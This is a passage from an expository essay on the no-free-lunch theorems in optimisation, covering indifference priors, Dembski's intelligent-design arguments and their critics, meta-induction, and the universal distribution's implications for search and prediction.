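1. Divide the 2^60 inputs into 2^40 blocks according to their first 40 bits. Each block has 2^20 inputs.
2. Run the method on f for 2^20 evaluations. It enters at most 2^20 of the 2^40 blocks, so there is some block that it enters with a probability of at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million.
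3. Change f only inside that block. Give one input the new value 61, and give the others any values from 0 to 60.

Until the method evaluates an input in the block, it gets the same values as on f and evaluates the same inputs. So it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding the new optimum. The function can take any of 61 values at each of the other 2^20 − 1 inputs in the block, which gives more than 2^(6,200,000) such functions.

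Most of those functions are irregular inside the block and need millions of bits to specify. If we leave the values at the other inputs in the block unchanged, f* is the counting function with a needle added, and its program is longer by at most 60 bits plus a constant. There are 2^20 simple functions of this kind, which is exponential in n but a tiny share of the total.

For these simple functions, a direct count gives a stronger result. A deterministic method visits 2^20 inputs when run on f, and it misses a needle at any other input. It therefore fails on all but about one in a trillion of the 2^60 functions that add a needle to f. This is true of every deterministic method, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another.

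"Fails" here means missing the exact optimum. A hill climber on the counting function with a needle still reaches 11…1 after 61 evaluations, unless it finds the needle on the way. The value at 11…1 is 60, the second best among all 2^60 inputs. The theorem uses only the order of the values, so whether second best is good enough depends on what the values stand for. The needle might be only slightly better than 11…1, or it might represent the only effective drug in a library.

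Igel takes the theorem as a warning about benchmarks. A method can do well on a test function and badly on another function that is almost as simple and has the same value on almost every input. But if f is positive, a method that uses only the ranking of the values behaves the same way on f, f² and log f, so a test on one covers all three.

Droste, Jansen and Wegener conclude that a search method can succeed only on functions that give it the right hints. Limits on steepness, number of peaks and program length differ greatly in how well they exclude functions that give the wrong hints. A rule that flipping one bit may change the value by at most one excludes every function that adds a needle to the count of ones, because the needle's value is at least two above that of some neighbour. A limit of two peaks allows all of these functions, since each can have peaks only at 11…1 and at the needle.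 A limit on program length also allows them all if it is a little more than 60 bits above the length of the program that counts ones.

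## Whether "most functions" tells us about the function at hand

Almost all functions are incompressible, but it does not follow that a practical objective is probably incompressible. That conclusion needs a second premise:

1. Almost all functions from X to Y are incompressible.
2. We should treat a practical objective as an arbitrary member of the set of all functions from X to Y.
3. So a practical objective is almost certainly incompressible.

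The first premise is a theorem, so the argument depends on the second. The theorem only gives proportions, so "arbitrary" must mean that every function is equally probable. This is true if somebody fills in the table by tossing a fair coin, but few objectives arise this way. The usual defence of the premise therefore appeals to ignorance. If we know nothing about a function, we seem to have no reason to think one possibility more probable than another.

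Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference. It works well for a die because the six faces are physically alike and everyone agrees that they are the possibilities to count. But there are several ways to divide up the possible objective functions, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Three ways to be indifferent

There are 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of eight points in a fixed order. One person gives each function equal probability. A second gives equal probability to each possible number of ones, from 0 to 8, and divides each number's share equally among the functions with that many ones. A third counts how often the value changes from one point to the next, gives equal probability to each possible number of changes, from 0 to 7, and divides each share equally among the functions with that many changes.

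| Equal probability for each | Probability of a constant function | Probability of an eighth zero after seven zeros | Do all search methods tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| function | 2/256 | 1/2 | yes |
| number of ones | 2/9 | 8/9 | yes |
| number of changes | 1/8 | 7/8 | no |

In the second row, the function that is 0 everywhere has probability 1/9, because it is the only function with no ones. Eight functions have a single one, so the function with seven zeros followed by a one has probability 1/9 × 1/8 = 1/72. After seven zeros, only these two functions remain possible. The first is eight times as probable as the second, so the last value is 0 with probability 8/9.

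The first two rows meet Igel and Toussaint's condition that shuffled versions of a function have the same probability, so search methods tie on average. The second person can predict values but still has no guidance on where to look next. In the third row, 00001111 has a probability of 1/112 and its shuffled version 01010101 has a probability of 1/16, so the condition fails and one search method does better than another on some scores.

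The choice also determines whether the conclusion about compressibility is true. If all functions with 20-bit inputs and 1-bit values are equally probable, the chance that one compresses by more than 1% is less than one in 2^10,000. If every possible number of ones in the function's table of values is equally probable instead, the chance is about 88%, because a table compresses by more than 1% whenever its share of ones is below about 44% or above about 56%. The counting theorem holds in both cases, but the conclusion holds only in the first.

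All three people can claim ignorance. A fourth could weight functions by the length of their programs, which the next section covers.

### Carnap's measures and Hume's problem

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared the first two weightings in his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*. A state description specifies which properties each individual has, and a structure description specifies only how many individuals have each combination of properties. If the individuals are points and the property is having the value 1, a state description is a function and a structure description specifies only how many ones the function has. Carnap's measure m† gives equal weight to each state description, and his measure m* gives equal weight to each structure description. He rejected m† in favor of m* because m† makes learning from experience impossible.

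He later placed both in a continuum. If s of the first n values are zeros, the probability that the next value is 0 is

(s + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where λ is a number that we must choose. With λ = 2, this is the second weighting and gives 8/9 after seven zeros. With λ = 20 it gives 17/27, or about 63%. As λ grows without limit the answer approaches 1/2, which is the first weighting. The first weighting is therefore an extreme case, in which no amount of evidence has any effect. Shuffled versions of a function have equal probability for every λ, so search methods tie throughout the continuum.

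David Hume argued that we cannot infer anything about unobserved cases from observed ones unless we assume that they resemble each other. Giving every function equal weight also makes an assumption, that the observed values are irrelevant to the unobserved ones. This is a strong claim about the world, and ignorance does not justify it. Hume's argument applies to m* too, since logic alone does not show that the future will resemble the past.

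Evidence can help to decide between the two weightings unless we start out certain of one, because no evidence can change a probability of 100%. Suppose that someone gives the first weighting a probability of 99% and the second 1%, then finds that the first 20 values of a function with many points are all 0. The probability of this is 2^(−20) under the first weighting and 1/21 under the second, so the odds move from 99 to 1 in favour of the first weighting to about 500 to 1 against it.

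### Fitness functions and design

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, has used an argument of this kind to support intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of an intelligent cause. The objective here is fitness, which measures how well an organism with a given DNA sequence survives and reproduces. Evolution resembles a local search because mutation changes the sequence slightly and natural selection favours the fitter versions. Dembski wrote in 2002 that the no-free-lunch theorems "dash any hope" of producing specified complexity by evolutionary algorithms. His term "specified complexity" refers roughly to arrangements that are very improbable and also match an independent pattern, such as a working biological motor.

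In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, Dembski answers the objection that the no-free-lunch theorems average over too many functions. He grants that considering a smaller class of fitness functions avoids the theorems, but argues that "all such focusing and constraining imparts information", and that the origin of this information then needs explaining. His term for this problem is displacement, and he regards the theorems as only one instance of it.

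His argument therefore doesn't rule out that the actual fitness function suits evolution. In *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012), he writes that evolution requires finely tuned fitness functions that are smooth enough, do not isolate local optima and reward increasing complexity. He doubts that biological fitness has these properties, and says it would be a remarkable feature of nature if it did. He cites the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who asked where such functions came from and answered that no one knows.

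Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), replies that a uniform distribution over functions is a very poor model of how nature produces fitness. Under this distribution, the values at different points are independent, as with two fair dice when all 36 outcomes are equally probable. He compares the no-free-lunch theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down deck, where no order of turning over the cards is better than another.

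Häggström agrees with Dembski that blind search could not produce complex organisms. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences of up to three billion letters, and he estimates that at most one in 10^1,000 of them produces such an organism. If fitness values were independent, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and given the rate of human mutation, nobody would be alive.

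A genome of three billion letters has nine billion neighbours that differ in one letter. If viable sequences are as rare as one in 10^1,000 and scattered at random, the expected number of viable neighbours is about 10^(−990). Many people carry single-letter changes without harm, so the observed fitness function is nothing like a typical random one. Häggström accepts that the argument would have posed an interesting challenge to biology if the evidence had shown the opposite.

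Taken literally, the uniform distribution does not even support Dembski's claim that targets are hard to find, because good values are common in almost every function. The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* quotes a calculation that 916 random samples have a 99.99% chance of including a value in the top 1%. To make good sequences rare, Dembski must fix how often each fitness value occurs and treat only the arrangements of those values as equally probable. The no-free-lunch theorem still holds then, and so does Häggström's objection about neighbours.

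Some objections to Dembski fail. The biologist Allen Orr argued that the theorems do not apply because environments, and therefore fitness functions, change over time. Dembski answers that a changing function is equivalent to a fixed one on a larger space. Häggström also rejects Orr's point, because Wolpert and Macready proved a version of the theorem for functions that change over time. That version averages over every possible way of changing, so it also needs an assumption like premise 2.

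### The search for a search

Dembski's more general argument is about how nature came to have a successful search. In *The Conservation of Information* (2006), he imagines someone who finds buried treasure with an accurate map. Most conceivable maps of the island mark the wrong place, so finding the right map seems at least as hard as finding the treasure.

His theorem starts from a blind search that succeeds with probability p. It then considers a search chosen at random from many, and assumes that their average probability of success is at most p. At most a share p of them can be certain to succeed, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above p. For the same reason, at most a share p/q can succeed with probability q or more. The mathematics is correct, but the assumption about the average plays the same role as premise 2. It amounts to assuming that nature's search was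 drawn at random from a collection that does no better on average than blind search.

In the 2012 article, Dembski illustrates the theorem using six items, with item 6 as the target. Rolling a die finds it with probability 1/6. A machine that delivers item 6 half the time, and each of the others one time in ten, does better. But there are six possible machines, one favouring each item. Dembski explicitly applies the principle of indifference to give each machine a probability of 1/6. He multiplies this by the 1/2 chance that the right machine delivers item 6, gets 1/12, and concludes that the search has become harder.

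This leaves out the other five machines, each of which delivers item 6 one time in ten. They contribute 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12, which brings the total back to 1/6. Choosing a machine at random therefore leaves the chance of success unchanged. This result requires all six machines to be equally likely to be chosen. If a factory makes only machines that favour item 6, the chance is 1/2, but we would have to examine the factory to know that it does.

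Dembski makes the same complaint about a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which evolves the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" by keeping the strings that match it in the most places. A similar function exists for every other phrase, so Dembski says that Dawkins put the answer in when he chose this one. He is right that the function contains the phrase, which takes about 133 bits to specify (28 characters, each a letter or a space). But the function for any of the other 10^40 or so strings of this length is just as easy to climb. The search is easy because of a regularity that all these functions share, and the choice of function determines where it ends. Dawkins replied that the program was never a complete model of evolution, in which the criterion is survival, not resemblance to a distant target.

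Other critics object to the collection of searches used by Dembski and his co-author Robert Marks. The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) points out that it includes many searches that ignore fitness or prefer lower fitness. Most of these searches are impossible once organisms with different fitness reproduce at different rates. The biologist Joe Felsenstein adds that distant parts of a physical system usually interact weakly, which makes fitness functions much smoother than random ones.

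Winston Ewert, writing for the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, partly agreed. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015) quotes him as accepting that weak long-range interactions should make fitness "somewhat smoother than random chance". He counts this smoothness as a source of some "active information", Dembski and Marks's term for whatever makes a search better than blind search.

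The remaining disagreement is about whether any departure from uniformity needs a special explanation. Every non-uniform distribution favours some outcomes and so contains active information about them. A reader of Uncommon Descent (2009), a blog that supports intelligent design, pointed out that if active information always comes from intelligence, every non-uniform distribution has an intelligent source. Gravity would then need a designer just because rainwater collects in valleys more often than on hilltops.

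Häggström sees the smoothness of fitness as an example of a pattern found throughout science, that like causes tend to have like effects. One can still ask why the laws of nature have this property, but the rarity of smooth functions makes it improbable only if the laws were selected with an equal chance for every function. Dembski still defends his position in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*. There he summarises a 2025 monograph that presents the conservation of information as a law of nature which, like the second law of thermodynamics, states what cannot happen.

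### Wolpert on the uniform average

David Wolpert, who proved the original theorem with William Macready, does not accept premise 2. The two write that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not be uniformly distributed, and that they chose the uniform distribution mainly for theoretical reasons. Wolpert also rejected Dembski's use of their work, calling it "fatally informal and imprecise" (quoted by Orr in an article reproduced in Leiter Reports, 2005).

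But Wolpert and Macready think that the theorem has practical consequences even when the distribution is not uniform. A method's expected score is

the sum over all functions f of P(f) × (the method's score on f),

where P(f) is the probability of f. A method does well if it scores highly on the functions that are probable. Knowing that P is non-uniform is not enough to choose a method, because we also need to know which functions it favours. A problem may have plenty of structure of a kind that hill climbing cannot use.

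They support this by also averaging over all possible distributions P. If there are only two functions, the first with probability r and the second with probability 1 − r, and every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally probable, then the average of r is 1/2 and each function again has probability 1/2. The same symmetry applies to any number of functions, so averaging over distributions gives the uniform distribution. This is consistent with Igel and Toussaint's result that a randomly chosen distribution almost never makes all methods tie. Almost every distribution favours some methods, but different distributions favour different ones, and these advantages cancel in the average.

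This shows that asserting that structure exists is not enough to justify a particular method. It does not independently support the uniform distribution, because giving every distribution equal weight applies the principle of indifference again, this time to distributions instead of functions. Dembski's "search for a search" uses similar reasoning.

Wolpert and Macready also say that if practitioners know something about a problem but do not build it into their method, P is "effectively uniform". This describes how the practitioner chose the method. The function keeps its structure even if the practitioner ignores it, and a method chosen without using that knowledge may happen to suit it. Wolpert and Macready claim only that nothing guarantees this in advance. They also caution that, without further assumptions, a method's past success on a function gives no reason to expect success on the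 rest of it.

### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that we can nevertheless justify relying on track records. His 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved* defends meta-induction, which predicts by combining other methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods that have done well so far. Schurz accepts that we cannot prove that any method will be reliable, but he argues that meta-induction is optimal in the long run among the methods whose predictions we can see, whatever the world is like.

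The argument relies on a theorem from the theory of machine learning. In a standard version, m methods each predict a number between 0 and 1 in every round, and the loss is the distance from the true value, 0 or 1. The meta-inductive method predicts a weighted average, in which a method with a total loss of L so far has the weight e^(−ηL), for some fixed η > 0. The proof tracks the sum of these weights:

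1. The sum starts at m. After n rounds it is at least e^(−ηB), where B is the total loss of the best method.
2. If the meta-inductive method has a loss of l in some round, the new sum is at most e^(−ηl + η²/8) times the old one.
3. If the meta-inductive method's total loss is M, it follows that e^(−ηB) ≤ m × e^(−ηM + η²n/8).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best value of η gives

M ≤ B + √(n ln m / 2).

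With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, the meta-inductive method loses at most about 107 points more than the best of the 10, or 0.011 per round. The bound holds for every sequence of values, without any assumption about probabilities.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction, which implies that all methods have the same average success over all sequences. Schurz discussed the apparent conflict in a 2017 paper, and a small example with three-bit sequences shows why there is none. One method always predicts 0, and the other predicts the more common value so far, or 1/2 if there is a tie. A prediction earns one point minus its loss.

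| Sequence | Always 0 | More common value so far |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 001 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 111 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both methods average 1.5 points, but the second hedges and never scores less than 1. Any method that always predicts 0 or 1 gets every prediction wrong on one of the eight sequences, and so scores 0 there. Wolpert and Macready had already noted in 1997 that search methods with equal averages can differ in this way, with one doing much better than another on a few functions and only slightly worse on many.

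Wolpert replied to Schurz in a 2023 article, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. He accepts that meta-induction offers a free lunch, but says it is one of many that exploit correlations between different methods' errors. The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out such advantages because they compare methods in isolation. He also stresses that the theorems apply beyond the uniform distribution. Loosely speaking, one method beats another under as many distributions as it loses under.

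Schurz's guarantee is relative to how well the available methods perform. If the values come from a fair coin, the best of 10 methods will be right about half the time over 10,000 rounds, and meta-induction will do no better. But if one of the methods predicts well, meta-induction will soon do nearly as well. This gives us a reason to follow successful methods without first deciding whether the function is random. However, the theorem gives no probability that the function is structured, so it neither supports nor refutes premise 2 of the typicality argument.

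Wolpert's last objection concerns the two weightings Carnap started with. He says that Schurz favours a distribution that is uniform over the frequencies of bits, as m* is, and that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Suppose a box holds 100 gas molecules, each in the left or the right half. If every arrangement is equally probable, the chance that all are on the left is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). If every number of molecules on the left is equally probable, the chance is 1/101, and we would often see gases gather at one side of their containers. Equal weight on arrangements is therefore the better assumption for gas molecules. Häggström rejects that assumption for fitness because the observations there contradict it.

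## Weighting functions by the length of their programs

The universal distribution gives functions with short programs more probability than functions with long ones. It assigns each function f from X to Y the probability

m(f) = C × 2^(−K(f)),

where C is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit in a function's shortest program halves its probability. By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^(−K(f)) add up to at most 1, so C is at least 1. It also has an upper limit that depends only on the machine, because the function that is 0 everywhere always contributes a fixed amount to the sum.

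### Coin tosses as programs

There is another way to define the distribution. Suppose we give a universal machine X and Y and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as its program. Let M(f) be the probability that it prints the table of f and halts. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so

M(f) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print f.

The coding theorem states that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor:

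2^(−K(f)) ≤ M(f) ≤ 2^c × 2^(−K(f)).

The left half holds because the shortest program is one of the programs in the sum. The right half means that all the longer programs for f, however many there are, add at most a constant factor. To prove it, we use M to build short programs:

1. Run all programs in parallel. For each function, keep a running total of the probability of the programs that have printed it so far.
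2. Whenever a function's total reaches a new highest power of 1/2, say 2^(−j), give the function a new code word of j + 1 bits.
3. The code words for f use up at most M(f) of the sum in Kraft's inequality, so all the code words together use up at most 1. We can therefore choose them so that none is the beginning of another.
4. The shortest code word for f has at most log2(1/M(f)) + 2 bits. A fixed decoding program can repeat steps 1 and 2 to find the function it belongs to, so K(f) is at most log2(1/M(f)) plus a constant.

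### The case for the universal distribution

Everitt and colleagues argue that if an unknown computer program generated the objective function, it is more natural to spread probability evenly over programs than over functions. They consider it a weak assumption that a program generated the function, since many people believe that the universe is computable, perhaps with some randomness.

Their other argument is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If a simple polynomial matches the first hundred values of a function, most people expect it to match the next one. The uniform distribution rules out this inference. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that if every sequence of sky colours were equally probable, green would be as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years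 of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption absurd for real situations and recommends the universal distribution because it assumes only that some kind of structure exists.

The strongest formal argument is a property called dominance. For every computable distribution P there is a constant c such that, for every function f,

m(f) ≥ 2^(−K(P)−c) × P(f),

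where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for P. This holds because a program can print f from a description of P and a code word of about log2(1/P(f)) bits.

Dominance limits how badly a predictor based on m can do. Suppose it predicts the values of f one at a time, and its loss on each value is −log2 of the probability it gave to that value. The probabilities multiply to m(f), so the total loss is log2(1/m(f)) bits. If f really comes from P, this total exceeds the loss from predicting with P by at most K(P) + c bits, however long the table is. The uniform distribution offers no such guarantee. On the function that is 0 everywhere, its loss is N bits, the full length of the table.

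### Objections to the universal distribution

Assuming that a random program produced a function is much stronger than assuming that a computable process did. Tossing a coin for each value is also a computable process, in the sense that a short program can calculate the probability of every table, but it produces the uniform distribution. Most physical processes are also not universal machines. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines simpler kinds of machines and finds that some of their simple outputs are improbable. For one such machine, a finite-state transducer, predictions based on complexity were right only 63% of the time. Simple outputs are still often more probable than complex ones on these machines, but exceptions are not rare.

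The distribution also depends on the choice of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that switches to ones after the tenth zero. But in a language with a built-in instruction for the switch, the switching program can be shorter, and the next bit is then more likely to be 1. Without a reason to prefer one language, the theory does not determine which bit to expect.

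Dominance also limits this problem. If a 200-bit compiler translates between two machines, a predictor based on one has a total log loss at most about 200 bits higher than a predictor based on the other. That difference is negligible for a table of a million values, but in a search that stops after a hundred evaluations, the choice of machine can determine every prediction.

Defenders reply that predictors based on different machines almost surely converge as the data increase. They answer the objection that m is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it, for example by limiting the programs' running time. Neth argues that these replies conflict, using a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which the predictor gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it never does better than guessing. The sequence is computable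 because the predictor is. Every computable approximation therefore fails on some computable sequence. Different approximations can fail on different sequences, so they may never converge.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) adds that the advice to approximate the ideal has almost no content, because for any computable prediction method we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a method relies on and where they hold.

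Sterkenburg's best-known objection is that the success of Solomonoff's predictors does not justify Occam's razor. These predictors favour simple sequences and provably converge to the right predictions on any computable source of data, so advocates infer that favouring simplicity leads to the truth. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) replies with a theorem that describes the same predictors without mentioning simplicity. Each is a weighted mixture of all effective sources, meaning those whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below. Any such mixture converges if it includes the true source, whether or not the weights favour simple sources. The proof therefore assumes that the source is effective and concludes that the predictor works on effective sources.

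*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) summarises this objection and considers the question still open. On a finite set of functions, the weights do matter, but the argument is more directly circular. A predictor based on any distribution P has a total loss of log2(1/P(f)), which is low if P gives f a high probability. For the universal distribution, the loss is at most K(f), so the guarantee is useful only if f is simple, and whether real objectives are simple is what we wanted to know.

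### Random functions keep a fixed share

Everitt and colleagues write that the universal distribution "concentrates on structured functions". This is true of individual functions, since a simple function is far more probable than any particular random one. But there are so many random functions that together they keep a fixed share of the probability.

Every function has a program that just copies out its table. If the copying instruction takes a bits and the table takes N, then 2^(−K(f)) is at least 2^(−N−a). There are 2^N functions, so together they receive at least

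2^N × 2^(−N−a) = 2^(−a).

Fewer than one function in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits, so almost all of this probability belongs to random functions. The share does not shrink as the table gets longer. If coin tosses generate the program, the first *a* tosses produce the copying instruction with probability 2^(−a), and the remaining tosses fill in the table at random.

For 20-bit inputs and 1-bit values, let b and d be the lengths of the fixed instructions for a needle function and for the function that is 0 everywhere:

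| Functions | How many | Probability of each, at least | Probability together, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 1 | 2^(−d) | 2^(−d) |
| Needle | 2^20 | 2^(−20−b) | 2^(−b) |
| Random | almost 2^(1,048,576) | 2^(−1,048,576−a) | about 2^(−a) |

The random functions' share of the probability depends on the machine. If the copying instruction takes 10 bits, the guaranteed share is about one in a thousand, and if it takes 100 bits, about one in 10^30. We could also build a machine that runs the rest of the program on U if the first seven bits are all 1, and otherwise copies a table. This machine is universal, and no function's complexity is more than 7 bits higher on it than on U. Yet when we feed it coin tosses, it fills in the table at random with a probability of at least 127/128. So we cannot tell from the theory alone whether most of the probability belongs to structured functions.

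But evidence can change the shares. A table filled in by coin tosses has probability 2^(−100) of starting with 100 zeros, so seeing them is strong evidence against the copying program.

### Some search methods do better than others

The no-free-lunch theorem fails under the universal distribution. Streeter proves this with a simple function h that has a large number G of shuffled versions. Coin tosses produce h with a probability of at least 2^(−K(h)). If all search methods tied on every score, each shuffled version would have to be as probable as h, and the total would be at least G × 2^(−K(h)). This is more than 1 if

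K(h) < log2 G,

so the methods cannot all tie. With 20-bit inputs, h can be the last bit of the input. Its program is short, while log2 G is about 1,048,566.

Everitt and colleagues give a condition that depends only on the size of X. They compare the complexity of a function with a needle at the first point to that of a function with a needle at a complex point. Once X is large enough, the two functions have different probabilities even though they are shuffled versions of each other.

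This shows only that the methods differ on some score, so Everitt and colleagues also consider a score that people care about, the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum. They compare two methods that search nearly the whole domain in the same order, leaving only the domain's first point and a few points that have no short description. If every value so far is 0, the maximum is more likely to be at the first point than at any other remaining point. The method that tries the first point and then a complex point therefore does better on average than the one that tries the same two points in reverse order. The methods are otherwise identical, so the advantage that the proof guarantees is less than one evaluation.

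Larger gains are possible. The probability of the needle function whose needle is at the first point never falls below a fixed positive value, however large X is. Trying that point first instead of last saves |X| − 1 evaluations on this function, so this function alone contributes an average saving that grows in proportion to |X|.

### The average search still takes time proportional to |X|

Everitt and colleagues prove that no method can improve on random search by more than a constant factor in the average number of evaluations. The proof uses needle functions, which are simple but slow to search. For n-bit inputs:

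1. Each of the 2^n needle functions has a program of n + b bits, and so a probability of at least 2^(−n−b).
2. Any search method takes (2^n + 1)/2 evaluations to find the needle, averaged equally over these functions.
3. Needle functions therefore contribute at least 2^n × 2^(−n−b) × (2^n + 1)/2 = 2^(−b) × (2^n + 1)/2 evaluations to the overall average.
4. All other functions can only add to this.

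No search needs more than 2^n evaluations, so the average grows exactly in proportion to the size of the domain. This holds even for uncomputable methods, including the best possible one for this distribution.

For computable methods, they prove a similar result about other scores. A short program can simulate a given method on every function and print one on which the method does worst. That function's complexity is at most the length of the method's program plus a constant, so its probability does not shrink to zero as X grows. If higher scores are worse, the method's average score is therefore at least a fixed fraction of its worst score.

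The fraction may be tiny. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a method with a 100-bit description, where the fraction is of the order of 2^(−100), and they consider the linear growth mainly of theoretical interest. Suppose b is also 100. With 20-bit inputs, the bound from needle functions is about 2^(−81) evaluations, which is useless because any search takes at least one. With 300-bit inputs, the bound is about 8 × 10^59 evaluations, but an average that high could come entirely from needle functions with a combined probability of one in 10^30. A method could still find the maximum of every other function within 300 evaluations, so we can infer little from the bound about a typical search.

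Random functions have a similar effect if their values have enough bits to make the maximum unique. Their share is at least about 2^(−a), and finding the maximum of one takes about half of all possible evaluations on average.

### Prediction is easier than search

A predictor based on the universal distribution has a total log loss of at most K(f) bits, in whatever order it visits the points. Each time it gives the true value a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss grows by at least one bit, so this happens at most K(f) times in the whole table. If b is 100, the predictor makes at most 120 such mistakes in more than a million predictions on a needle function with 20-bit inputs, but finding the needle takes about 524,000 evaluations on average.

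Everitt and colleagues say the difference arises partly because a search method must choose between informative points and points likely to have high values. The domain is also finite, so the method has less time to use a good model once it has found one.

The limit on mistakes does not determine when they occur. This matters in supervised learning, where a learner sees the values at some training points and must then predict all the others without further feedback. Under the uniform distribution, every learner gets half of the remaining 1-bit values wrong on average. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner can do better under a version of the universal distribution if it has seen all but a fixed number of the values and X is large enough. They call this result "extremely weak" because it does not establish how much better the learner can do.

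They obtain a more useful result for a learner that always chooses the simplest function consistent with the training data. The choice of training points is crucial. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen 4-bit strings and f is the first bit of the input. If the learner is trained only on the eight inputs that begin with 0, it will probably choose the function that is 0 everywhere, which is wrong on the other eight. (With so few inputs, which function is simplest depends on the machine.) If the training points are chosen at random, they are likely to include both inputs that begin with 0 and inputs that begin with 1.

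Let θ be the share of points used for training. If the training points are randomly chosen, the share of errors on the remaining points is at most about

(2K(f) + K(X) + c) / (|X| × (1 − θ) × log2(1/(1 − θ))).

The proof is another incompressibility argument. The learner's function agrees with f at every training point, so the two functions can differ only at other points. Someone who knows both functions can therefore describe the set of training points more briefly, saving log2(1/(1 − θ)) bits for each error. But a randomly chosen set has no short description, so the total saving cannot exceed the number of bits needed to describe the two functions and X, plus a constant. K(f) appears twice because the learner's function is at most as complex as f.

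With 20-bit inputs and 10% of the points for training, each error saves 0.152 bits. If f takes 500 bits and the other terms total 1,000 bits, the learner makes at most about 13,000 errors on the remaining 944,000 points, or 1.4%. This guarantee applies to each simple function separately, so objectives need not come from the universal distribution. However, f must be simple, and finding the simplest consistent function is uncomputable.

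### Sampling candidates by algorithmic probability

*Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* applies the same weighting to candidate solutions instead of functions. Its sampling method feeds coin tosses to a universal machine that is given n, and evaluates the n-bit strings the machine prints. The machine prints a string x with probability about 2^(−K(x|n)), called the algorithmic probability of x. An outcome with probability q takes 1/q draws on average, so the method finds a unique best solution x* after about 2^(K(x*|n)) draws, while uniform sampling takes 2^n. If x* has 300 bits but a 40-bit program can print it, the method needs about 10^12 draws instead of 2 × 10^90.

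If x* is complex, the method is slower than uniform sampling by at most a constant factor, because the copying program can print any candidate using n bits plus the copying instruction. This factor may still matter in practice, since a 20-bit instruction can make the search a million times slower.

When X contains all n-bit strings, the best solution is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the function. For a family of functions of bounded complexity, such as counting ones, the expected number of draws therefore stays bounded as n grows. This is consistent with the proof that the average search takes time proportional to |X|, because that proof averages over all functions, including needles at complex points.

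Consider a needle at a point of complexity k. The function has a probability of about 2^(−k−b), and sampling takes about 2^k draws to find its needle. It therefore contributes about

2^(−k−b) × 2^k = 2^(−b)

draws to the average, whatever k is. There are 2^n needle functions, so together they contribute about 2^(n−b) draws, which is proportional to |X|. The method finds simple optima exponentially faster than uniform sampling, but the average over the universal distribution still grows linearly because complex needles are so numerous. It is a good choice for someone who has reason to expect a simple optimum.

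Counting draws ignores the time needed to produce them. Dingle and Hutter warn that computable approximations to algorithmic probability may be slow or inaccurate. They relate their proposal to Levin search, which tries programs in an order that penalises both length and running time. Replacing algorithmic probability with the Speed prior, a computable distribution with the same two penalties, gives a randomised version of Levin search. Levin designed his search for problems whose solutions can be checked, such as finding an input that produces a given output. When a sampler draws the maximum of an unknown function, there is no such check to rule out a better candidate.

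## Evidence that real objectives are compressible

The universal distribution gives useful guarantees only for functions with short programs. The simplest evidence that real objectives have short programs is that computers can evaluate them.

### The storage argument

The objective in Streeter's genetic-algorithm example, described earlier, gives each 500-byte string a 4-byte value, so a table of all its values would take 2^4005 bits, or about 4 × 10^1205. No computer could store that table, but the objective's compiled code is shorter than the table by a factor of more than 10^1000.

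The inputs don't have to be this long for the argument to work. With 1-bit values, a table for 60-bit inputs already takes 144 petabytes. But the argument fails for small domains, where people do use incompressible functions because the tables are small enough to store. Suppose a bank gives each of 10,000 cards a random four-digit PIN. The function from cards to PINs almost certainly has no program much shorter than its table, but the table is only about 133,000 bits, which any phone could store.

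### The selection objection

Streeter's evidence comes from functions that somebody has already programmed, and the code for such a function is a compressed description of it. Even if almost every interesting question had an incompressible objective, nobody could write those objectives down, so the ones in use would still be compressible.

Someone choosing a search method for programmed objectives can ignore this objection, because every function the method will run on is compressible, whatever the reason. Streeter's theorem on functions of bounded length then applies. But the objection matters if we want to conclude that nature favours simple functions, or that the next objective measured in a laboratory will be simple.

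Some objectives are measured by experiment, so nobody has to program them. In drug design, for example, the patient's body determines the value of a mixture. A storage limit still applies. If the laws of physics are computable and the response is deterministic, a description of the laws and the apparatus is a program for the function. By Lloyd's estimate, that description has at most about 10^90 bits, far fewer than 10^1205. This limit is weak, because a program of 10^90 bits could store an unrelated value for every point that anyone will ever evaluate.

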